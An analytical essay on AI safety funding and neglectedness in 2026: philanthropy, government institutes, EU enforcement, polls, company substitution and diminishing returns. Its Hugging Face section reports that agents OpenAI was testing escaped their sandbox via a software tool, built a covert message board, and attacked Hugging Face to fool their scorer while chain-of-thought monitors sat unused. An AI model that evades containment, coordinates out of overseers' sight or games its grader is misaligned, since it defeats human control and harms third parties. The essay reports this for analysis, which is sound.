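Wild Animal Initiative's director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. AI safety has only partly applied that lesson. Coefficient Giving's share of the funding in Manifund's table falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026 if every funder meets its target, but only to 69% on the cautious figures. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in SFF's main 2026 round. Other sources are linked too, because the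 OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff all hold shares in AI companies, and a crash in the industry would hurt them all at once.

### Compared with spending on building AI

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public, 44 times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The gap between AI safety and the whole industry is larger, since this was only one company's share sale. But Anthropic can spend the money over several years, and it will spend some of it on serving customers or on safety research. The company has 5,300 employees, nearly five times as many people as McAleese found in the entire AI safety field.

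Ratios like these don't measure neglectedness as the formula defines it, though they are a popular way to argue that AI safety is neglected. An extra dollar raises a $1.85 billion budget by the same proportion whether the industry spends $80 billion or $800 billion. There is also no reason to think the right ratio is close to one to one, since training a leading AI model takes enormous numbers of chips, while drafting a law or checking another group's experiment mostly takes people. How much funding the field needs depends on how hard the safety problems are, so a hundredth of the industry's spending could be enough, or even a tenth could be far too little.

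A comparison of philanthropy with company spending also counts some safety work as part of building AI, because Anthropic funds its in-house alignment and interpretability research from its own budget.

The industry's spending affects how much time the field has to work. If heavier investment brought transformative AI in five years instead of ten, AI safety would have about $9 billion to spend before then instead of $18.5 billion, at $1.85 billion a year, and researchers would have half as long to learn from their mistakes. Growth rates are a better guide to this effect than the ratio of industry to safety spending in any one year. Anthropic's revenue rose nearly fourteenfold, from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while philanthropic funding for AI safety roughly tripled.

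## Whether government action and public concern have become work on catastrophic risk

The funding totals so far leave out governments. Both governments and voters have paid far more attention to AI since 2023, but ministers can hold summits and voters can tell pollsters that AI frightens them even if hardly anyone new works on preventing a catastrophe.

Carl Shulman's test, from the discussion that Rockwell started in 2023, helps show whether government action and public concern have become work on catastrophic risk. He looked for more than a few hundred people working on the problem itself, and for governments putting it ahead of conflicting goals, such as winning a race to build the technology.

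### The Covid-19 comparison

Shulman had Covid-19 in mind. Even after it killed millions of people, Congress treated pandemic prevention as a low priority and rejected the Biden administration's plan. Engineered pandemics, which could be deadlier than natural ones, stayed off the agenda. Shulman thought AI safety could also stay neglected despite public attention, because it had always had a lot of press coverage relative to the number of people working on it.

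Vasco Grilo objected that Shulman was treating the rest of the world's efforts as worthless. He argued that Covid-19 may have drawn more people into ordinary pandemic work, some of which also helps against the worst pandemics, and that governments might now spend more once an outbreak begins. Shulman repeated his point that only specialists try certain kinds of work, and added that this work has its own curve of diminishing returns.

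American biodefence spending has risen by more than half since 2019, so money has followed attention. How much it helps against an engineered pandemic depends on what it buys. A bigger stockpile of flu vaccine does little against a new pathogen, whereas sewage monitoring that can detect any pathogen could help a lot. Likewise, a security engineer who stops spies from stealing a powerful AI model may reduce catastrophic risk without ever thinking about it.

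Another commenter, harfe, complained that Shulman hadn't said how many people would be enough, and offered 15,000 full-time scientists as an example of a clear answer, without endorsing the number. Shulman's "few hundred" is only a minimum. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so the field has passed that minimum, but most of these people work for nonprofits, universities and companies, and far fewer work for governments.

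### Summits and institutes since 2023

Governments first took up catastrophic AI risk together at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models.

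The mood had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025, where, as Startups Magazine noted, Britain and the United States refused to sign an agreement on making AI "safe" and "transparent". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

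The new names are a poor guide to the work. The British government said its institute would leave bias and free speech aside and concentrate on serious risks with security implications. This focus arguably brought it closer to what Shulman meant by the problem itself. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment among its research areas, along with control (overseeing AI systems that are somewhat misaligned) and autonomy (including whether AI systems can copy themselves or evade control). It tests leading models before their release and has more than 100 technical staff.

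The American centre has had a harder time. According to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now also the centre's acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

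### What the institutes spend

Britain's science ministry gave the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The ministry described this as enough to maintain current operations. So Britain planned to hold the institute's budget roughly flat while philanthropists were tripling their giving. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as the British institute.

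The European Commission set up the EU's AI Office in 2024 to help carry out the AI Act. According to the Commission, the office has six units, whose subjects include robotics and health. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says it employs more than 140 people, with over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The total is about what the Commission originally planned (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower number for the unit that evaluates advanced models, perhaps because the figures are from different dates.

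None of the three publishes how much it spends on catastrophic risk, so the last column of the table is a rough estimate. The British institute gives seven examples of its research areas. Three (alignment, control and autonomy) bear directly on AI takeover, two (cyberattacks and safeguards against misuse) bear partly on catastrophe, and two (human influence and societal resilience) mostly concern other harms. If all seven cost the same, between three sevenths and five sevenths of the institute's budget goes to catastrophic risk. The EU figures assume that each employee costs €150,000 a year.

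| Body | Yearly budget | Part that concerns catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million (about $80 million) | $34–57 million |
| US CAISSI | $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| EU AI Office, safety and compliance units (71 people) | About $12 million | About $7 million (safety unit only) |
| **Total** | **About $102 million** | **$41–74 million** |

The $102 million is less than 6% of the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in 2026, and the part that clearly concerns catastrophic risk is 2% to 4%. Counting these bodies therefore hardly changes how neglected AI safety looks in dollars. The table leaves out institutes in other countries and public research programmes such as AI Forge, run by the American agencies DARPA and NSF, so the government total is higher. Governments can also do things that donors can't, such as demanding access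 to a company's model, so their spending may achieve more per dollar than grants.

British spending is about to rise. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. If that covers the three financial years to 2029/30, the institute's budget will grow from £60 million to £100 million a year. The same package gives £165 million to AI biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Worry about AI may be leading Britain to fund some of the pandemic preparation that Shulman found missing after Covid-19, although part of the money will go to known priority pathogens.

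Some public research money is hard to separate from private money. The UK institute's Alignment Project funds outside research from a pool of over £27 million, and Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund among the project's backers. Nobody has published how much each gave. The pool is therefore not all government spending, and the philanthropic totals probably already include part of it.

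### Which rules carry penalties

A regulator with 40 safety staff could still achieve a lot if companies had to obey it, as they now do in the EU. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at the rate it did in the first half of 2026, a 3% fine would be just under $1 billion.

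The EU's AI Act explicitly covers catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), companies with the most advanced models must address the risk of losing human control, as well as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or later, but these cover uses such as hiring and credit and have little to do with catastrophe. Most of the rules that matter for catastrophic risk remain on schedule, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the EU's powers over general-purpose models.

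The main doubt is whether the Commission can use these powers. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Commission had attracted some excellent researchers but hadn't found a head for the safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says that the safety and compliance units have 71 people combined and that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Lawfare cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

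*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This shows some activity, but an order that delayed a major model would be much better evidence that the law constrains companies, because a company would lose something by complying.

California has gone further than the US federal government. A law signed in September 2025 requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than these companies could be fined in Europe.

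The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a board committee review the results. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that some of the companies were already taking some of these steps. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation for now. By November the administration still hadn't said how it would check whether the companies kept their commitments.

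The November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security isn't binding either. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord six weeks earlier.

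Voluntary agreements can still be useful. If companies get used to outside auditors, a later law that requires audits will be easier to pass and to follow. But a company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is the situation Shulman's test covers.

### When safety conflicts with other goals

The United States currently fails the second half of Shulman's test, because its policy puts first the competing goal that Shulman gave as an example, "racing to the precipice". On the day of the accord, Trump said he would "never stifle" the growth of AI, and he described AI development as a race with China that has no second place. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that he has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), the stated purpose of the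 "Super Intelligence Force" he announced in October was to keep America ahead in AI.

The budget supports the same conclusion. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge that would fund CAISSI for 500 years at its present budget. The ratio is some evidence of the government's priorities, though it doesn't measure neglectedness.

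Not everyone in Washington agrees with the president. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved a bill in June that would put the centre into law and authorise funding for it. In August, members of Congress asked why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money. Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. He agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents, but then told reporters that he hadn't really wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead.

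Britain is harder to judge. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, will spend £1.6 billion on AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The AI Security Institute will get about £360 million in the same period if the new money arrives by then. Safety testing therefore gets a far larger share than in the United States. But a government can fund both AI research and safety testing without choosing between them. It would have to choose if the institute found that a model was too dangerous to release and the company disagreed.

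The EU has come closest to choosing safety over a competing goal. It began enforcing its AI law despite American opposition to international AI regulation, and it backs a proposal by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU had set the enforcement schedule in 2024, so it was not reacting to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, two weeks before enforcement began. Unlike in the Covid-19 case, the law was already in place when the warning came.

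### What people tell pollsters

Public concern about AI also ranges from general unease to fear of extinction, and which of these a poll measures depends on its wording. The table lists four 2025 polls of American adults.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | 5,023 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
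| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May | 3,128 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
| YouGov, summer | US adults | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October | 2,000 | When, if ever, should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

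(The questions are shortened.)

The Pew result shows that general worry about AI is common and has grown since 2021, when only 37% were more concerned than excited. People who say they are more concerned may be thinking of jobs, fake videos or children's homework, so their answer is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. Gallup's question has a similar problem because it combines AI safety with data security, so someone who mainly wants companies to protect personal data would say yes.

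YouGov asked Americans directly about extinction in both 2023 and 2025. In April 2023, 46% of more than 20,000 respondents were concerned. This fear had spread little by 2025, despite two years of news about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found the most support for a drastic policy, but its respondents had just read a description of superhuman AI, which may have made them more cautious.

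Respondents can also say that something is concerning without having to give anything up. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Gallup regularly asks an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI. A politician who read all these polls could reasonably conclude that voters would welcome AI safety laws but wouldn't punish anyone for failing to pass them.

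AI became a more important political issue in 2026, partly because of data centres. NPR describes bipartisan local opposition to them and says the White House meeting in September was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. Trump said the companies would respond to the opposition with more money for local schools or steps to reduce energy costs. Those measures might satisfy people angry about their electricity bills, but they would do nothing about AI takeover. Blocking data centres could still slow AI down, whatever the protesters' reasons, unless the companies build elsewhere, as Trump suggested they would.

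Some campaigners do want action on catastrophic risk. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. In 2023, quinn, a participant in Rockwell's discussion, predicted that AI safety would come to resemble climate change. Quinn expected that advocates would no longer be able to say that nobody was paying attention, and would have to argue that much of the attention was incompetent. The data centre protests fit that prediction fairly well.

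### Political money on both sides

Political campaigns further complicate the idea of neglectedness, because some people working on AI policy oppose each other. The usual formula counts all resources that go to a problem as if they served the same goal. If AI companies spend $100 million to defeat safety laws, the formula counts the subject as more crowded, even though the laws' supporters are needed at least as much as before.

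The effect of extra money on a political contest can depend on how spending is split between the sides, even when the total is the same. Suppose two sides spend $50 million in total on a vote about an AI safety law, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. If supporters have $5 million and opponents have $45 million, an extra $1 million for the supporters raises their chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same gift adds 1 point if each side has $25 million, and only 0.2 points, a ninth of the first figure, if supporters have $45 million.

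The model simplifies how money affects votes, but it helps explain why older advice about political giving became less reliable in 2026. Industry lobbyists far outspent supporters of AI safety laws in 2025, and AI safety groups and donors then put $48 million into the 2026 elections.

People at the same AI company don't always take the same side. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's biggest employee donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, who supported states' right to pass AI safety laws, and to groups backing him, although the company's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Bores to lose. At Anthropic, staff and executives gave to the same side.

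Money spent to promote AI regulation also only partly goes toward preventing catastrophe. A candidate who wants to regulate AI may care most about children, jobs or electricity prices, so a donor who helps elect one might get a law on chatbots for teenagers. Each large gift from supporters of AI safety also gives the other side a reason to raise more. In the contest model, if both sides double their spending from $25 million to $50 million, the chance of passing the law stays at 50%, even though total spending has risen by $50 million.

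## Whether AI companies would do the same safety work anyway

AI companies also pay for safety work, which affects what would have happened without a given grant, hire or project. If a company would soon have paid for the same research, a donor who pays for it first adds little, even in a field with very few people.

### The substitution argument

A September 2026 version of this argument starts with a profit-seeking company that funds safety work until the next dollar spent on it would earn only as much as a dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work earns money by protecting the company's brand and preventing harms that would bring lawsuits or regulation. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful and earns money through better products.

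If outsiders produce some of the safety research that the company wanted, the company gains less from its next dollar of safety spending. It therefore moves money elsewhere until the returns on safety and other spending match again. In the extreme case, it cuts its safety budget by exactly what the outsiders spent, and the total amount of safety work stays the same.

If a $10 million grant funds research and a company would have done 80% of it within a year, only $2 million of the grant adds to the research that eventually gets done. The other $8 million makes research happen up to a year earlier. If that is worth a tenth as much as the research itself, it adds the equivalent of $0.8 million, and the grant does as much good as $2.8 million spent on equally useful research that no company would have done. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within three years might use a third instead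 of a tenth, which raises the total to about $4.7 million.

The company also saves $8 million, a small sum for a leading AI company even if it all goes to capabilities. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on infrastructure and compute (computing power) in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), and $8 million is less than a thousandth of that. The company might also use some of the savings to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In that model, moving compute from customers to safety doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. By the same logic, moving it back to customers wouldn't bring dangerous models any closer. The main drawback of the grant is that the $10 million could have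 funded something else.

The result depends heavily on the 80% figure, which a donor has to guess. It also depends on which 80% of the research the company would do. Companies will tend to choose the commercially useful part. If the remaining 20% holds half of the research's value for preventing a catastrophe, the grant is worth $5 million before counting speed.

A company that does the same safety work might also keep it private. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a former OpenAI employee who remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications. Researchers avoided some projects because they didn't expect permission to publish. A public version of the same research would still help every other company.

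The argument's second mechanism is that companies and governments put more effort into safety after visible incidents, and less as incidents become rarer. Work that only prevents visible incidents may therefore replace effort that the next incident would have prompted. But an AI system that hides its aims causes no visible incident to react to, and a takeover would come too late for anyone to learn from it. Governments also don't always react much to visible incidents, as Congress showed after Covid-19.

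### What companies are known to spend

Few companies publish a safety budget, so outsiders rely on rough measures such as headcount. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough count of about 373 full-time safety staff at four AI companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI reportedly had two or three.

Headcounts don't measure how much computing power researchers use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. Research and development done by AI systems used about 12%.

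Even 6% could be a lot of money. If half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending went to research and development, and that week in July was typical, safety work used about $300 million in the third quarter, not counting staff pay. The one-half share is a guess, but if it were a fifth, the total would still be $120 million from one company. For comparison, philanthropists expect to give AI safety about $460 million per quarter in 2026.

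It is unclear how much of this work reduces catastrophic risk. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can label it as either safety or capabilities work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to define capabilities work in a way that would hold up even if companies relabelled their work to avoid limits on it. They concluded that no classification could reliably show whether an activity ends up improving capabilities, and preferred to count too much as capabilities work rather than too little.

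Companies' publications give a mixed picture of their safety work and are a poor guide to their safety budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, from January 2026, found that the safety share of published research had risen slightly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. The fall at Anthropic may not reflect a cut in safety work, since its product teams, such as the one behind the coding tool Claude Code, may have started publishing more. The share rose at Google DeepMind even as safety researchers there privately described more trouble getting resources or permission to publish.

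### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tried to keep the agents off the internet. Agents in earlier training runs had already reached it through an internal tool for installing software, which they also turned into a message board.

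One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know about the message board. After an outage, they rebuilt the software tool, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had used the board and 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

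OpenAI had already built monitors for this kind of behaviour. They read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works, and covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but nobody had turned them on for these tests. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it had improved them by then and the July version might have done worse. The agents also ran without the instructions and controls that customers get with ChatGPT. Those safeguards can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests.

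So OpenAI put its best safeguards on the products it sold, as one would expect from the commercial argument. Other AI companies may do the same. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (*We can't trust them completely*, 2026) that AI companies had often not deployed safeguards on internal models.

In another way, the incident fits the argument badly. OpenAI paused some training, moved staff to security and alignment, and in late August still had its largest planned training run on hold. It described the costs and delays as significant. Running existing monitors on one more set of tests would almost certainly have been cheaper, so OpenAI seems to have done less safety work than was in its own financial interest. The substitution argument assumes that a company knows how much it will gain from spending more on safety, and in June OpenAI evidently didn't. Anyone who had persuaded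 it to run the monitors on those tests would have done a lot of good, even though the company already had a strong commercial reason to do so.

More money for monitoring research wouldn't have helped much, though, because the monitors already existed. Nobody had both the access and the authority to ask where they were running.

OpenAI does appear to have increased its safety work in response to the problem. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools in training or tests. It is also using significantly more compute for monitoring. A donor who was about to fund the same monitoring in June would now have much less reason to.

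### When competition tightens

How much a company chooses to spend on safety depends on the market. If a rival's progress makes spending on capabilities more valuable, the same profit motive that led the company to fund safety work will lead it to spend less on that work. The claim that companies "would do it anyway" therefore holds only while conditions stay roughly as they are.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The story drew on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute is a campaign group, so companies may not accept its grades. The index's rankings also don't show every company getting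 worse, since Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

That month, OpenAI also merged safety with research under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The merger needn't mean less safety work, and the people who build models may listen more to safety staff in their own department. However, it could make a later cut to safety work harder to spot from outside.

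Anthropic is the best candidate for an exception. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the board. But the duty to balance these interests doesn't set a minimum safety budget. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interpreted the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI.

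Suppose there is a 30% chance that competition leads the company in the worked example to drop the research. On average it then does 56% of the work instead of 80%, and the part of the $10 million grant that pays for work the company would not have done rises from $2 million to $4.4 million. Outside groups are partly insurance against such cuts, so funding them is worth more when companies are more likely to drop the research.

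### Who does the work, and whether anyone would buy it

Two people with the same job title can produce research of very different value. In an older comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a reader argued that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with the core problems. The reader guessed that effective altruists had done about 70% of the field's work by value. This guess mostly concerned academics rather than today's company teams.

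A researcher at an AI company who cares about catastrophe may notice when a fix only teaches a model to hide a problem, which someone who wants a better score on a safety test may miss. The altruist's contribution is the difference between their work and what the other person would have done in the same job. If the next candidate would do 70% as well, the altruist adds 30% of the value of their work by taking the job. High salaries make a good next candidate more likely.

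Joe Carlsmith studied risks from AI at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, then announced a move to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith 2025). Anthropic would presumably have hired somebody for this job anyway, since a model's character is part of the product. The move makes sense on altruistic grounds if Carlsmith makes different choices from the person Anthropic would otherwise have hired, and even small differences could matter because so many people use Claude.

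Other safety research has no obvious commercial use. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had still been room for such research, but that it was probably harder now to stay insulated from commercial pressure. In late 2025 Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

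A donor could see that as a gap to fill. It could also be a warning, because Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided". A company may drop research because it is unprofitable or because it isn't working, and outsiders often can't tell which. Donors who fund only what companies reject will be supporting work that companies wouldn't do anyway, but many of the ideas behind it may be bad.

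### Outside assessors

A company can hire excellent safety researchers, but it can't independently judge its own safety. If it pays an outside firm to do so, the firm has a reason to keep its client happy. Independent assessment is therefore one of the more reliable uses of philanthropic money, provided that companies give the assessors access.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say that, apart from the redactions they marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini notes that OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity but left the exact prompt out of its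 own report.

OpenAI named agents looking up solutions online as a primary cause of the attack. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task within hours of finding one another, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's account also mentions this motive but gives it less prominence. The difference in emphasis matters because trying to deceive the scorer is arguably more worrying than trying to copy the answers.

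Companies have since agreed to longer visits. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

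An embedded assessor might have asked in June why nobody was monitoring the ExploitGym tests. But companies host assessors voluntarily and decide how much access to give them, so assessors who want to stay may hesitate to be blunt. METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from leading AI companies, and Transformer describes friendships and romantic relationships across the field. Philanthropic funding can remove assessors' financial dependence on the companies, but not these social ties or the companies' control over access.

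### Which work companies are likely to fund

Commercial incentives are strongest for work that improves a product or prevents an embarrassing failure soon. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, lists training Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, developing its persona, and testing how it behaves in many circumstances, all of which customers want. The ratings below are rough judgements for late 2026.

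| Kind of work | Chance that companies fund it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training current models to behave well | Very high | It makes the product better |
| Safeguards on public products | Very high | Harm to customers brings lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | High since July 2026 | OpenAI's failure proved expensive |
| Interpretability | Medium | It can help with testing, but Google DeepMind has cut back |
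| Alignment methods for AI far more capable than today's | Low to medium | Any commercial benefit comes late |
| Independent testing and investigation | Access likely, independence impossible | A company can't be its own outsider |
| Drafting safety laws, or ways to verify a treaty | Very low | Strict rules would cost companies money |

Even the last row has exceptions, since Anthropic has given money to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The ratings can also change quickly. At OpenAI, monitoring of internal agents went from patchy to compulsory in about two months. Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to fund research on catastrophic risk, so past donors probably didn't waste much money by ignoring the chance that companies would do the work anyway. A grantmaker considering a two-year project now has to estimate what companies will be doing near its end, when their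 models will be more capable and failures more expensive.

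## Whether an extra dollar or worker now achieves less

AI safety has far more money and staff than it had in 2022, and companies now do some of the work themselves, so the next dollar or worker probably achieves less. How much less depends on how fast returns diminish and on whether the problem itself has changed.

### How far marginal impact should have fallen

If returns are logarithmic, a field with resources r does k ln(r) of good, where ln is the natural logarithm and k combines scale and solvability. The next dollar does k/r of good. Philanthropic funding grew from about $0.3 billion in 2022 to an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. If k stayed the same, the next dollar now does 16% as much good as it did in 2022. For it to do as much good as it did then, k would have to be 6.2 times as high.

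Returns might diminish more slowly. If marginal impact falls with the square root of spending, quadrupling a field's money halves the value of the next dollar. An extra dollar would now do 40% as much good as in 2022, and k would have to rise only 2.5 times to make up the difference.

| Growth since 2022 | Marginal impact left, logarithmic | Rise in k that cancels the fall | Marginal impact left, square root | Rise in k that cancels the fall |
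|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion to $1.85 billion | 16% | 6.2 times | 40% | 2.5 times |
| $0.3 billion to $1.44 billion (cautious 2026 total) | 21% | 4.8 times | 46% | 2.2 times |
| $0.2 billion to $1.85 billion | 11% | 9.3 times | 33% | 3.0 times |
| 400 to 1,400 workers | 29% | 3.5 times | 53% | 1.9 times |
| 700 to 1,400 workers | 50% | 2.0 times | 71% | 1.4 times |

These figures leave out company and government spending. The omission matters less if Shulman is right that specialists' work has its own curve of diminishing returns.

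The table also treats money and people separately, although each makes the other more useful. A researcher can do more with a large computing budget, and a new project needs someone to run it before its funding can achieve anything. One standard way to model this is to calculate the field's "effective resources" by multiplying funding by the number of workers and taking the square root. If impact grows with the square root of effective resources, the next dollar does 35% as much good as in 2022 and the next worker 62% as much (using the first and fourth rows).

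The logarithmic rule is hard to believe over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. Funding has since grown about 200-fold, so under the rule a dollar should now do about 1/200 as much good as it did then. Some early grants were probably much better than today's, but a 200-fold drop across all grants seems too large. More likely, k has risen, returns diminish more slowly than the rule assumes, or donors in 2017 couldn't find the best projects.

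### What may have changed k

Powerful AI now seems closer to many people. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in September that they now expected it sooner because of progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the revenue of the leading AI companies. Someone whose probability of powerful AI within ten years has risen from 25% to 50% should place twice as much value on work that helps only if it arrives by then. Offsetting the fall in marginal value under logarithmic returns would require a 6.2-fold rise in probability, which is impossible for anyone who started above 16%.

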